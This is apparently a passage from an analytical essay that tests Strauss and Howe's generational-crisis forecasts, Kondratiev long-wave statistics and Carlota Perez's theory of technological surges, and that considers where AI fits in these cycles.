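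Strauss and Howe deserve some credit for predicting the spark. Howe told Lichtenberg (2023), in *The creator of 'generational research' on why Taylor Swift is the 'iconic' millennial*, that 2007–08 was "very close to what we predicted", and three years is a small error for a forecast made a decade ahead. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s is also much rarer than an ordinary recession. But the newsletter publisher Porter & Co. goes too far when it advertises Howe's latest book as the sequel to the classic that predicted the 2008 crash. Strauss and Howe predicted only a spark of some kind, and their five sample scenarios were a money fight between the states and Washington, nuclear terrorism, a federal budget stalemate, a new disease, and a threat of war in the former Soviet Union.

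The historian David Kaiser, on his blog History Unfolding (2023), says that versions of all five have happened. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a budget stalemate had already shut down the federal government in the winter of 1995–96, before the book came out, and the new disease arrived in 2020, twelve years after the start of the Crisis it was supposed to set off.

Strauss and Howe also forecast that political and economic trust would "implode". The forecast was bold for the boom of the late 1990s, and Americans' trust in their institutions is certainly low now. But the opening pages of the same book describe trust in nearly every institution as already falling to new lows, and a widespread fear that the country was rotting from within. Anyone who simply extended that trend would have made the same forecast.

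Some smaller predictions are easier to check. Strauss and Howe expected a currency devaluation to cripple the Boomers' finances, and Alexander points out that it didn't happen. He also objects to their suggestion that Generation X could become the largest generational voting bloc, because he considers it much smaller than the Boomers. But their relative sizes depend on the birth years used, and Strauss and Howe's Generation X covers more years and more American births than their Boomers do.

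The forecast's most important error was about scale. Some sort of national trouble was likely within twenty years anyway, so the hard part was predicting an upheaval comparable to the Civil War, which didn't happen.

### How the dates moved

Sympathetic readers have disagreed about when the Crisis began. Kaiser, a close friend of Strauss who has used the theory in two books, recalls that Strauss at first took the attacks of September 11, 2001 for the start, although they came earlier than the theory predicted. Strauss changed his mind when the country only became more divided. Kaiser did too, but has since gone back to 2001. The economist Miles Kimball, who writes Supply Side Liberal, judged in 2018 that the predictions had done very well, and dated the Crisis from about 2003, as the Iraq War began to go badly. Howe settled on 2008.

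The forecast end of the Crisis has moved further than its start. In his May 2020 talk, Howe said the Crisis would run until 2030, with the 2020s as its climactic decade. In *The Fourth Turning Is Here*, Howe (2023) expects the climax by the early 2030s. On an undated page, his employer, the investment research firm Hedgeye, still gives 2020 as the year the 1997 book predicted for the climax, and calls the theory "remarkably predictive".

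Kaiser identifies two changes that allowed for the later ending. Howe now describes a "double regeneracy". A regeneracy is the point in a Crisis when the country unites under a new order, and Howe finds two in earlier Crises, such as the New Deal followed by victory in the Second World War. He counts Donald Trump's election in 2016 as the first regeneracy of the present Crisis. Kaiser can't see how an election that split the country qualifies, and takes it as evidence that the old political order was bankrupt.

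Howe also changed the length of generations. He and Strauss had given the Boomers 18 years of births, but he gives the Millennials 24, from 1982 to 2005. He argues that generations are getting longer, so a Crisis could last 25 years or more.

Delaying the climax makes every generation older when it arrives. When the United States entered the Second World War in 1941, the GI generation was between 16 and 40 years old. In 2031 the Millennials will be between 25 and 49, so some of the young Heroes will already be in midlife. The theory also calls for an elderly Prophet, the "gray champion", to lead the country through the Crisis. Franklin Roosevelt was 59 at the time of Pearl Harbor, and the youngest Boomers will be 70 or 71 in 2031. Howe can reply that people now stay healthy and hold on to power for longer, and recent presidents bear that out. But the participants in the Crisis he now expects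 will still be older than those in the one he and Strauss described.

Howe has also been flexible about Trump. In May 2020 he said that Trump was stuck in the third turning and was not a fourth-turning leader. His 2023 book treated Trump's first victory as a regeneracy. In a more recent interview, as summarized by the financial interviewer Adam Taggart, Howe said Trump's tariffs and immigration crackdowns fit the fourth turning because they break up rigid institutions. These views don't strictly contradict each other, since a leader can wreck an old order without building the next one. But it is hard to think of anything Trump could have done that would have counted against the theory.

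Eighteen years have passed since 2008, and by Howe's dates the climax is still to come. By the same point after the crash of 1929, the Depression and the war were over and the next High had begun.

### The Millennials

Strauss and Howe also made forecasts about the Millennials, whom they named in 1991, when the oldest were about nine. They expected these children to avoid the kind of gulf that had separated the Boomers from their own parents. *Millennials Rising* (2000) described them as upbeat, engaged teenagers who could become the next "Great Generation".

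The forecasts of behavior were fairly accurate. Crime and births among American teenagers fell for most of the following two decades. Howe also points to a generation that put great effort into schoolwork and pleasing others. Few people were predicting well-behaved teenagers in 1991, though by 1997 Strauss and Howe had some evidence to go on, and noted that crime and several other bad trends might already have stopped getting worse.

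The forecasts were much less accurate about Millennials' mood. In his 2023 book, Howe describes Millennials as perfectionists who are often "chronically stressed" and doubt that capitalism works for them. He presents this as the natural result of so much striving, but it doesn't match the forecast that they would be "upbeat".

The cycle's key forecast was that Boomer leaders would mobilize the Millennials as Roosevelt had mobilized the GI generation. About ten million of that generation served in the war, by Kaiser's count, and millions of women worked in factories. In History Unfolding, Kaiser argues that the Millennials might willingly have accepted a similar mobilization after 2001 or 2008, but nobody asked them to. George W. Bush spoke of a generational struggle while cutting taxes and declining to bring back the draft. Barack Obama did not turn public anger at the banks into sweeping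 reform.

Howe thinks the mobilization is still to come. Whether his forecast has failed or could still come true depends partly on when the Millennial generation ends. Kaiser, like many professors who saw a change in the freshmen arriving in 2014 or 2015, starts Generation Z in 1997, so the youngest Millennials are about 30 today. By Howe's dates, the youngest are about 21, the right age for Heroes.

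### Critics and replies

Scholars have mostly been hostile to the theory. Shelby, in *We've Been Here Before*, quotes Michael Lind as writing in the *New York Times* that most of the predictions were "as vague as those of fortune cookies". That is true of much of the book, but not of the dated forecast, which was specific enough to fail. Francis Fukuyama called Howe's historical turning points arbitrary, and the list of Crises supports this criticism. Peter Turchin, who has his own cyclical theory, complains that Strauss and Howe stretch and trim the historical record to fit a cycle they had already settled on.

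Alexander thinks the archetypes are the weakest part. The Prophets include religious leaders, atheists, managers and warriors. George Washington and the corrupt New York politician Boss Tweed are both Nomads, and Andrew Jackson shares the Artist label with Walter Mondale. One could test this by asking historians to pick the archetype from short biographies with the dates removed. If they did no better than one in four, the rate expected from guessing, the labels would carry no information.

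Howe and Strauss have answered that they never expected everyone in a generation to be alike. But they consider generation at least as powerful as class, race, sex, religion or party, and believe it is far more so. That is a large claim, and when Frank Giancola reviewed the evidence for *Human Resource Planning* in 2006, he found that research did not generally support the emphasis on generational differences. Howe also says that historians write as if 55-year-old leaders had always thought the same way. He has a point, because leaders who fought in a war may well approach the next one differently from leaders who protested against it, but historians can study that without believing in turnings.

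His best reply is that the human lifespan explains the length of his cycle, while many theorists of long cycles have no such explanation. This makes his theory more respectable than numerology, but a lifespan doesn't determine the date of a crash or a war, and gaps that range from 69 to 110 years suggest that it determines little about the timing.

Kaiser accepts the earlier American Crises, which makes his objection more interesting. He thinks they depended on a relationship between governments and citizens that began with the American and French Revolutions and has now broken down. Lincoln and Roosevelt could appeal to the memory of previous struggles, but Americans no longer share that memory or trust Washington to lead them. On this view, the cycle was real for about two centuries and then stopped. Kaiser says the ten or fifteen years after 2023 will show whether he or Howe is right.

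### Howe on technology and AI

In Financial Sense's *The Age of the Intelligent Machine*, an interviewer asks Howe where he stands between optimists, who expect robots to create more jobs than they destroy, and pessimists, who expect them to end up doing most people's work. Howe's dates for the Crisis don't depend on the answer, because he derives them from the ages of generations.

He and Strauss rejected the suggestion that rapid invention was making generations shorter. They said the cycle would keep its length as long as people entered adulthood at about 21, midlife at about 43 and old age at about 65. In 1997 they also warned that every Crisis had brought more destructive weapons and a greater willingness to use them. By their reasoning, AI could make a Crisis far more dangerous, but it would change the date only if it changed the ages at which people start work, take charge and retire.

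## Long economic waves and the search for them in the data

Strauss and Howe had to decide which events counted as a Crisis, whereas Nikolai Kondratiev, who ran the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow in the 1920s, looked for his cycle in prices, wages and coal output. Other economists can therefore redo his calculations. Many have, and they still disagree about whether the wave exists. Much of the disagreement comes from how they process the data before testing it.

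### What Kondratiev measured

Kondratiev first set out the idea of long waves in a 1922 book on the world economy during and after the First World War, according to *Cyclical Dynamics in Economics and Politics in the Past* (Grinin, Devezas and Korotayev, 2014). He then collected 25 data series, most of them English or French, the oldest going back to 1780. *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023) lists series on wholesale prices, interest rates, wages, foreign trade, savings deposits, and the production of coal, iron and lead. Kondratiev concluded that there was a cycle of about 50 years as well as the ordinary business cycle of seven to eleven years.

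Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, give his dates:

| Wave | Upswing | Downswing |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 1790 to 1810–17 | 1810–17 to 1844–51 |
| Second | 1844–51 to 1870–75 | 1870–75 to 1890–96 |
| Third | 1890–96 to 1914–20 | From 1914–20 |

In production, a downswing normally means slower growth, since output itself rarely shrinks for more than a year or two.

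The wave is easiest to see in prices. English wholesale prices peaked in 1814, 1873 and 1920, with low points in 1849 and 1896. Van Ewijk, an economist who tested for the wave in 1982, traces Kondratiev's belief in a cycle of growth to this pattern. But the pattern disappeared after the Second World War, and even before then it may have had little to do with growth. Some early theorists attributed it to the inflation that major wars cause. The theory matters for AI only if there is also a long wave in output.

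### How removing a trend can add a wave

Coal output grew so much in the nineteenth century that the growth would hide any wave in it. Kondratiev therefore processed his figures in two steps:

1. He fitted a smooth trend curve to each series and subtracted it. The most flexible of these curves was a cubic, *a + bt + ct² + dt³*, where *t* is the year.
2. He averaged the remaining deviations over nine years at a time, to smooth away the business cycle.

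The second step is a moving average, the operation Slutsky used to produce waves from lottery numbers. The first step can also create waves, and simple algebra shows why.

Data must cross a cubic trend fitted by least squares at least four times, whatever they measure. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a curve, makes the deviations from a cubic trend add up to zero, and they still do if each is first multiplied by *t*, by *t²* or by *t³*. They therefore also add up to zero if each is multiplied by the value of any cubic in *t*. If the data crossed the trend three times or fewer, some cubic would be positive wherever the data lie above the trend and negative wherever they lie below it. Multiplying each deviation by the value of that cubic would give no negative numbers, so the total could not be zero.

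Kondratiev fitted a cubic trend to English prices from 1780 to 1914. Four crossings of that trend divide the series into five stretches, alternately above and below it. That makes two and a half waves, averaging 54 years each over the 135-year period.

Jagged data would cross the trend many more times. But prices and output drift slowly, and the nine-year average removes many of the smaller crossings, so the number left may be close to the minimum. The swings in English prices are visible without a trend line, so this doesn't explain them away. It is a much bigger problem for output, where the wave appears only after growth is subtracted.

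For English coal, iron and lead, Kondratiev fitted a curve with a squared term, which the data must cross at least three times. These records cover only 63 to 76 years, and he found waves of 42 to 44 years in them, compared with 53 years in English prices. If the method were creating the waves, shorter records would produce shorter waves. However, these records cover only the later part of the period, when the wave in prices was also shorter.

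The economist George Garvy complained in 1943 that Kondratiev "failed to formulate clearly what the trend stands for". This is a serious objection because calling a deviation a boom assumes that the trend is the economy's normal path, and a cubic trend has no particular economic meaning. Ivanov argues in *Critical Analysis of the Thesis for the Long Waves of Kondratiev* that both steps can produce false long cycles. Pollock thinks economists exaggerate the danger and argues that the filters they commonly use today can't create such cycles, but that argument applies to newer methods than Kondratiev's.

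Hecht reran Kondratiev's regressions and got nearly the same coefficients, so the arithmetic was sound. But Kondratiev took many of his published dates from the raw figures. In his smoothed deviations, English prices first peak in 1803 and reach their next low point in 1830, but he published the dates as 1814 and 1849. He also dated the first low point in American prices to 1790, a year before his American figures begin.

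### Schumpeter's clusters of innovation

Kondratiev explained the wave mainly by the slow accumulation of capital. He insisted that its causes lay inside capitalism, and that wars, inventions and gold discoveries were partly products of the wave. Soviet critics, including Trotsky, replied that outside events drove it. The Soviet state held Kondratiev in a political prison and executed him in 1938.

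The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who promoted Kondratiev's work in the West, attributed long waves to innovation. In his account, a few entrepreneurs introduce a new technology and earn high profits. Competitors copy them and invest heavily, so growth speeds up. Firms that keep the old methods become unprofitable and close. Once most of the economy has adopted the technology, the extra profits disappear and investment slows until another cluster of innovations arrives.

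Later writers linked each wave to particular technologies. In *Information and Communications Technologies for Sustainable Development Goals*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2018) summarize a common list: steam engines and textiles, railways and steel, electricity and chemicals, cars and petrochemicals, and finally information technology.

Clusters of innovations could explain why growth comes in bursts, but they don't explain why the bursts should be 50 years apart. Although Schumpeter's theory was based on feedback, in *Business Cycles* (1939) he drew the long wave as a regular curve of 57 years, with shorter cycles of nine and a half years and a little over three years on top of it. He never measured how well these curves fitted real data, and the economist Simon Kuznets criticized him for it in a review the following year.

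The order of cause and effect is also uncertain. Modis (2024), in *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, finds that innovations are most frequent when energy use is low relative to its trend, and suggests that slumps cause these clusters of innovation by making people more enterprising. Kondratiev had noticed something similar, and thought that inventions made in a downswing usually came into wide use at the start of the next upswing. That delay could reconcile Modis's finding with Schumpeter's theory, but only if it was about the same length each time.

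### Tests on output

Spectral analysis, the standard tool for finding regular cycles, breaks a time series into waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. The researcher then has to test whether the 50-year wave is stronger than random drift alone would produce.

Van Ewijk applied spectral analysis to prices and production in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Hecht reports that van Ewijk found a long wave mostly in prices, and only up to 1930. Korotayev and Tsirel list his study among several that found no long wave in national production. Van Ewijk considered three full waves the absolute minimum for such a test, but his data covered only about two and a half.

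In 1992, Rainer Metz reported long waves in the GDP of eight European countries between 1850 and 1979, and in an index of world production. He later withdrew both findings. *Do Kondratieff waves exist?* (Metz 2011) uses British GDP per person since 1830 to illustrate how outliers and breaks in the trend affect the search for long waves.

Korotayev and Tsirel themselves got a positive result. They analysed the annual growth of world GDP from 1871 to 2007, which avoids Kondratiev's trend curves, and found a wave of 52 or 53 years. They ran the test on several versions of the data:

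| Version | Share of variation due to the long wave | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Growth as recorded | About 5% | Not significant |
| Average growth substituted in 1914–19 and 1939–46 | At most 8% | Not significant |
| A constant rate substituted for all of 1914–46 | About 20%, including a 17-year cycle | 6–7% for the long wave alone, 4–5% with the 17-year cycle |

The significance is the probability that random drift would produce a wave this strong, and researchers usually want it below 5%. For the last version, Korotayev and Tsirel tried two constants, 1.5% a year (the average for 1914–46) and 3.2% (the average for the whole period).

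The long wave alone isn't statistically significant at the 5% level in any version of the analysis. It reaches that level only when combined with the 17-year cycle, which the paper treats as part of the same wave because it is a third as long. The paper acknowledges that its data cover fewer than three waves, but concludes that the analysis supports the wave's existence.

### What to do about the world wars

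The result depends mainly on how the researcher treats the years from 1914 to 1946. Korotayev and Tsirel had to replace the data for 33 of their 137 years, including the boom of the 1920s and the Great Depression, because replacing only the war years isn't enough.

The motive for removing the swings in growth between 1914 and 1946 from the data is reasonable. The wave moves world growth up or down by about half a percentage point, and those swings were so large that they could hide a wave of that size.

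But the Great Depression was the worst economic slump in the data, not a war, so a theory of long economic waves ought to explain it. Leaving out the wars is also awkward for anyone who follows Kondratiev. In a passage reproduced in *Seasonal and Secular Periodicities Identified in the Dynamics of US FDA Medical Devices* (2021), he held that the most disastrous wars and revolutions usually happen while a wave is rising. If the wave helps to cause wars, they can't be treated as outside interference with it.

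The remaining data cover 43 years before the gap and 61 after it. Their most striking feature is the boom after the Second World War. World growth averaged 4.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, then fell to about 3%. Much of the evidence for a repeating wave may therefore come from this one boom.

Korotayev and Tsirel also compare average growth in upswings and downswings. After 1870, growth is faster in each upswing than in the downswings next to it, with either set of dates they use. Before 1870 the pattern reverses. World growth was 1.3% a year in the upswing of 1851–75 and 1.7% in the downswing that followed. They attribute the reversal to the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that devastated China when its economy was nearly four times the size of Britain's. In Western countries alone, growth was faster in the upswing, as the theory predicts. The explanation is plausible, but the wave again appears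 only after the researchers exclude the effects of a war.

A negative test doesn't settle the question either, because a record this short would often fail to reveal a modest long wave even if one existed.

### Newer attempts to find the wave

Hecht makes the best recent case for Kondratiev. He splits each of 16 series from Kondratiev's data into a trend, three cycles and random noise. He estimates them together, which avoids a separate step of removing the trend that could itself create a wave. The long cycles average about 50 years. The model also estimates a damping factor between 0 and 1 for each cycle. A cycle with a factor near 0 dies out unless new shocks keep restarting it, while one with a factor near 1 sustains itself. All of Hecht's factors are above 0.98, which he takes as evidence for Kondratiev's view that the wave comes from inside the economy.

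However, Hecht's model includes a long cycle from the start. Its estimates of the cycle's length range from 39 to 61 years, which is a lot of variation for a single wave. The high damping factors are weak evidence that the wave would continue, because no series contains even three full cycles, which is hardly enough time for the wave to die out.

Modis uses physical quantities because he considers prices and GDP too unreliable. He finds that a regular 56-year wave accounts for about half of the variation in world energy use per person around its trend. But the same wave accounts for slightly more of the variation in strong Atlantic hurricanes, and a 54-year version accounts for three-quarters of the variation in American homicides. The figure for British wholesale prices, where the idea of long waves began, is 8%.

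A smooth wave is easy to match to a record with only two or three large swings. This is a more likely explanation for the similar patterns in the economy and hurricanes than a common cause, though Modis does consider a climate cycle. He admits that his confidence levels are "poor by scientific standards" and that American energy use has departed from the pattern since 1990.

### Forecasts that have come due

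Kondratiev's own forecast did fairly well. Day reports in *The Theory of Long Waves* that Kondratiev expected the declining wave after 1920 to bring long depressions and short recoveries, and the Great Depression began in 1929. The timing was less impressive, because world growth in the mid-1920s was among the fastest recorded up to then, and Korotayev and Tsirel are still unsure whether the downswing began in 1914 or in the 1920s.

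The best-known failed prediction came from Ravi Batra, an economist at Southern Methodist University. His book *The Great Depression of 1990* became a bestseller in 1987, the year of a stock market crash. Batra argued that growing inequality leads banks to make risky loans and feeds speculation, and that the United States has a great depression every third or sixth decade. He claimed that if the country escapes one after thirty years, as it did in the 1960s, the next will be especially severe.

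A recession did begin in July 1990, but it lasted only eight months. Unemployment peaked at 7.8%, compared with about 25% in 1933, and the economy then grew for ten years. Batra's forecast gave a clear date and scale, so readers could see that it had failed.

Korotayev and Tsirel offered two forecasts in 2010. If the 2008 crisis was a dip between two peaks, the upswing would resume in 2011 or 2012 and reach its maximum in 2018–2020. If the crisis was the end of the upswing, a long downswing had begun. They acknowledged that it was impossible to decide between the two, which left little that could prove them wrong.

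Akaev and Korotayev (2016) made a much more definite forecast in *Global Economic Dynamics of the Forthcoming Years*. Askar Akaev is a mathematician and the first president of Kyrgyzstan, and Korotayev was also an author of the first paper. They expected the slump to end in 2017 or 2018 and the upswing of a sixth wave to begin between 2018 and 2020. In the first paper, those years might have been the top of an upswing.

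Akaev and Korotayev also forecast an American recession for the autumn of 2017. They used an equation for stock market bubbles in which prices climb towards a critical date while oscillating faster and faster. The critical date is one of the equation's seven adjustable numbers, and fitting the equation to the Dow Jones index from 2009 to 2016 put this date at 19 October 2017. No recession came that autumn, and the Dow finished the year about 25% higher than it started. The next American recession began in February 2020, with the pandemic.

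The upswing is harder to judge, because they gave no figure for how fast the economy should grow. Their table shows world growth of 3.1% to 3.4% a year from 2012 to 2015, which they considered a depression. By the International Monetary Fund's figures, growth fell below 3% in 2019, collapsed in 2020, rebounded in 2021 and has mostly been a little over 3% since, no faster than in the supposed depression.

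They expected the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea to lead the upswing. American productivity has grown somewhat faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but growth in the other three has been slow. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020) concluded in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics* that developing countries now generate the wave in world growth. That fits poorly with the earlier forecast that the leaders in new technology would drive growth elsewhere.

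On the evidence so far, the forecast upswing did not begin between 2018 and 2020. The International Monetary Fund, which used no theory of long waves, was also too optimistic, with forecasts in the same table of about 4% growth in those years. A defender can blame the pandemic or say that the upswing started late. The upswing is also forecast to last until at least 2040, so AI could still produce rapid growth within it.

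### Which technology would drive the sixth wave

If new technology drives each long wave, people who forecast these waves should be able to say which technology comes next. Before 2020 they disagreed, and most didn't choose AI.

Korotayev and Tsirel reported in 2010 that some writers expected nanotechnology and biotechnology to define the next long wave, and they had some hopes for electric cars themselves. Wu and colleagues found three predictions in the literature: new materials, biotechnology and healthcare; sustainability; and intelligent technologies. They thought each could be partly right, but considered sustainability too general to define a wave.

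Akaev and Korotayev favoured "NBIC" (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science). They also mentioned a rival list, "MANBRIC", which adds medicine, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and robotics. MANBRIC's seven fields include some as broad as medicine and information technology, so the next important technology is unlikely to fall completely outside the list.

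Markku Wilenius and Sofi Kurki came closest to naming AI. Wu and colleagues cite them for predicting that intelligent technologies would mark a sixth wave from 2010 to 2050. AI also overlaps with the information, cognitive and robotics parts of the two acronyms. But Akaev and Korotayev's argument was about nanotechnology. They counted 30 years from the invention of the atomic force microscope in 1986 and concluded that nanotechnology was ready to spread on a large scale. They thought information technology could no longer raise productivity, although it would help to introduce its successors. Yet AI, which has since attracted enormous investment, runs on computer chips.

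### Where the present falls in the wave

Long-wave theorists also disagree about which phase the world is in.

| Source | Dating | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korotayev and Tsirel, pessimistic version | Fifth wave peaks in 2008–10 | Early downswing | Late downswing |
| *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory* | Fifth wave still rising in the 2010s | Upswing | Probably downswing |
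| Akaev and Korotayev | Fifth wave peaks in 2006, sixth begins in 2018–20 | Late downswing | Upswing |
| Wilenius and Kurki | Sixth wave runs from 2010 to 2050 | Early sixth wave | Middle of the sixth wave |

The start of the fifth wave is equally uncertain. Wu and colleagues put it in 1970 and Akaev in 1982, while the writers Korotayev and Tsirel surveyed put it between 1984 and 1991. Half a wave lasts about 25 years, so with differences this large, the same year can fall in an upswing on one dating and a downswing on another. An AI boom in the late 2020s would fit Akaev and Korotayev's dates, while a long slump would fit the dates of writers who think the fifth wave is still in its downswing.

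## Perez's technological surges and the place of AI in them

Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan researcher, agrees with the long-wave theorists that capitalism moves in swings of about half a century. But she studies great surges, in which one technological revolution spreads through the whole economy, rather than swings in output. In Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), she complains that long-wave theorists leave their upswings and downswings unexplained. Her approach avoids the arguments about trend lines and world wars, but it leaves fewer ways to test her theory. Readers can check whether events happened in the order she describes, and whether she was right about the present surge, the only one she had to describe before it was over.

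Perez's idea dates from the mid-1970s, when she joined a research team in Venezuela and looked for the structural causes of the jump in oil prices. She found that almost everything invented since the car used oil or electricity, or contained petrochemicals. She then asked what would drive innovation once oil was expensive, and settled on microelectronics, which were getting cheaper.

### How a surge unfolds

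Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The industries of the last revolution mature at about the same time, and their profits come under pressure. Investors look for something new and find it in an input that has become cheap, such as oil in the early 1900s or computer chips in the 1970s.
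2. In the installation period, financial capital (money in search of quick, high returns) pays for experiments and infrastructure, while governments mostly stay out of the way. Some people and regions get rich, others lose their livelihoods, and investment turns into a frenzy.
3. The bubble bursts. By then income is so concentrated at the top that too few people can buy what the new industries could produce, and share prices have lost touch with real values.
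4. Recession and public anger push governments to regulate finance and create demand for the new products. Perez calls this interval the turning point.
5. In the deployment period, production capital (companies that make and sell things) spreads the technology through every industry. After two or three decades its possibilities run out, and investors start looking for the next cheap input.

Mass production is Perez's favourite example. In a 2019 podcast, which Ben Thompson quotes in his technology newsletter Stratechery, she explained that the land between railway stations was cheap because people had no way to use it until they had cars. After the Second World War, governments encouraged suburban building and created welfare states that helped workers afford the houses, which they filled with electrical appliances. In her account, the technology for all this existed in the 1930s, but there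 was not yet demand for it.

Perez's theory is a feedback theory because no stage in the sequence has a fixed length. She writes that the turning point, for example, lasts until governments build institutions that suit the new technology.

| Surge | Opening event | Turning point | Years from start to turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's mill at Cromford, 1771 | 1793–97 | 22 |
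| Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | 1848–50 | 19 |
| Steel and heavy engineering | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant, 1875 | 1890–95 | 15 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | 21 |
| Information and communications technology (ICT) | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | 2007 to an unknown date | 36 |

The order holds up reasonably well, partly because Perez uses her terms loosely. In the steel surge, the crashes happened in Australia, Argentina and other distant markets, and hurt the London financiers who had promoted those markets. Europe's turning point after 1929 ends in 1933, the year Hitler took power. In her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, she wrote that the Nazi war economy could be seen as a deployment "of a sort".

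She also calls the deployment periods golden ages, which is harder to defend. Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022) points out that wage suppression and unrest marked the deployment of cotton and canals, from 1797 to 1829. Extreme inequality and violent strikes marked the deployment of steel and electricity. In Britain, the political settlements came only at the end of these periods, with the Reform Act of 1832 and the welfare reforms that began in 1906. If that is right, reform followed the spread of the technology in two of the four completed surges, but Perez's mechanism requires reform to come first. The post-war boom fits her account much better, and she seems to have generalized from it.

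### The golden age that didn't arrive

Perez's book came out in the slump after the dot-com crash. Its epilogue, dated June 2002, is titled "The World at the Turning Point", according to the contents list on her website. Thompson also interprets the book's introduction to mean that the dot-com bubble was the turning point.

Her early readers therefore expected deployment to come next. The economist Brian Arthur wrote in March 2002 that the golden age "has yet to come" (quoted in *In the press* on Carlota Perez's website). Harmon reports in *The Next IT Boom* (2003) that Arthur expected a new expansion to start that year. The investor William Janeway recommended her book in The Spectator's *The Fifth Great Wave Is Breaking Now* (2003) and expected the second phase to last some 20 years, until about 2023.

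This was a bold view in 2003. Larry Ellison, head of the software company Oracle, believed innovation in information technology was over, and the *Harvard Business Review* had just published an article called "IT Doesn't Matter". Perez's readers were right about the technology. By 2021 more than four billion people had internet access, and Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook had earned their shareholders some of the best returns of the previous fifteen years.

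But Perez doesn't count those years as deployment, because the broad prosperity of a golden age didn't come with them. She has revised her account several times:

| Year | Perez's position |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The dot-com crash has brought the world to the turning point |
| 2009 | The dot-com and 2008 crashes are one event, equivalent to 1929 in two stages |
| 2012 | The turning point began in 2007, and the pendulum is "ready to swing back" |
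| 2019 | The present is "the 1930s" |
| 2022 | The golden age is "long delayed" |
| 2025 | The installation period and the turning point have both broken the record for length |

The revision appears in Perez's *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009). Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who met Perez when she lectured at IBM in 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin. She has always answered that the necessary financial correction hadn't happened yet.

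Admirers sometimes credit the book with predicting the 2008 crisis too. Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, writes that Perez accurately predicted a turning-point crisis within about a decade. That is hard to reconcile with the book's epilogue, which placed the world at the turning point in 2002. Perez grouped the two crashes together only after the second had happened.

### Do the added reasons repair the theory?

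In June 2022 Perez published an essay on why the installation period had lasted so long. The summary in *Articles and Blogs* on her website gives three reasons related to the nature of the revolution and three related to its context, chiefly China and a global financial system decoupled from the real economy. According to Just Two Things, the first three are that the ICT revolution mechanizes mental rather than manual work, that it is global and so more complex, and that its infrastructure arrived late. The other three are the power of global finance, the age of political leaders, and China.

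An explanation added to repair a theory succeeds if it also predicts something new that people can check. The explanation that infrastructure arrived late comes closest to doing this. It implies that the delay should shrink once the networks are in place, and rich countries have had them for well over a decade. The explanation about mental work is also testable, but its prediction doesn't help Perez. If machines that do mental work spread their gains poorly, AI should make the problem worse and delay the golden age further.

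The other reasons are harder to use because global finance and China aren't going away, so they could explain a delay of any length. Just Two Things adds that China fits the original timetable rather well, since Tencent started in 1998 and Alibaba in 1999, and both grew along with the Chinese consumer internet. Perez also chose her six reasons after the delay had happened, and nobody can estimate the effects of six causes from only five surges.

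Perez's 2002 book says only that a golden age "can follow", depending on institutional and social choices. Her main claim is that broad gains require a crash and reform. The disappointing years since 2008 don't contradict that claim, but they can't confirm it either as long as any disappointing year counts as part of the turning point.

The theory would be easier to test if Perez defined a golden age by its results. Her 2012 paper already uses a suitable measure, the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez's figures for the share of American income that goes to the top tenth of taxpayers. That share was nearly half before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, and about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. She could predict that after the next major crash and a serious reform of finance, the share will fall below, say, 40% within 15 years. If it stayed near half, or fell without any crash or reform,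 she would be wrong.

Another, simpler explanation for the missing golden age is that deployment came on time but didn't bring one. Thompson argued in 2021 that the years after the dot-com crash had most of the features of deployment, including close cooperation between governments and technology companies. Some of that cooperation was in surveillance and censorship, in the United States as well as China. He wasn't sure he was right, but his reading doesn't depend on any of the six reasons, and it fits the 2002 book, in which Perez allowed for deployment under a dictatorship. Accepting it means giving up the idea that deployment normally brings shared prosperity, which is what attracts most people to the theory.

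### Is AI part of the fifth surge or the start of a sixth?

In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) argues that AI belongs to the ICT revolution. She defines a technological revolution as a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations", usually with a cheap input and a new infrastructure, so a single revolutionary technology does not count as one. AI depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so she regards AI as a possible third stage of the ICT revolution, after computers and the internet.

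Perez compares AI to plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the mass-production surge, chemists developed nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber. Synthetic materials entered every industry, made many skills obsolete and ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural materials. They changed almost everything people bought, but they belonged to the existing revolution of oil and mass production.

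In her interview with Lebdioui, Perez gives three tests for a technological revolution. The technologies must raise productivity and cut costs across the economy, they must share knowledge and skills so that progress in one helps the others, and they must provide a new infrastructure that expands markets. She was explaining why green technologies don't qualify, but the tests can also be applied to AI. AI could plausibly pass the first. It shares much of its knowledge with the rest of computing, which suggests that it belongs to the same family of technologies. It does badly on the infrastructure test, because data centres are new but AI reaches its customers over the existing internet.

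Perez's argument from dependence is weaker, because cars depended on steel and microprocessors depend on electricity, yet she counts both as the start of new revolutions. Her own history of steel raises another problem. Cheap Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, midway through the railway surge, and she says it was "not yet a revolution", but by 1875 it was the core of the next one. Someone in 1865 who compared steel to earlier improvements in iron would have been right for about a decade but wrong in the long run. Perez accepts that AI could likewise be a forerunner, and suggests that a sixth revolution might combine it with biotechnology and new materials.

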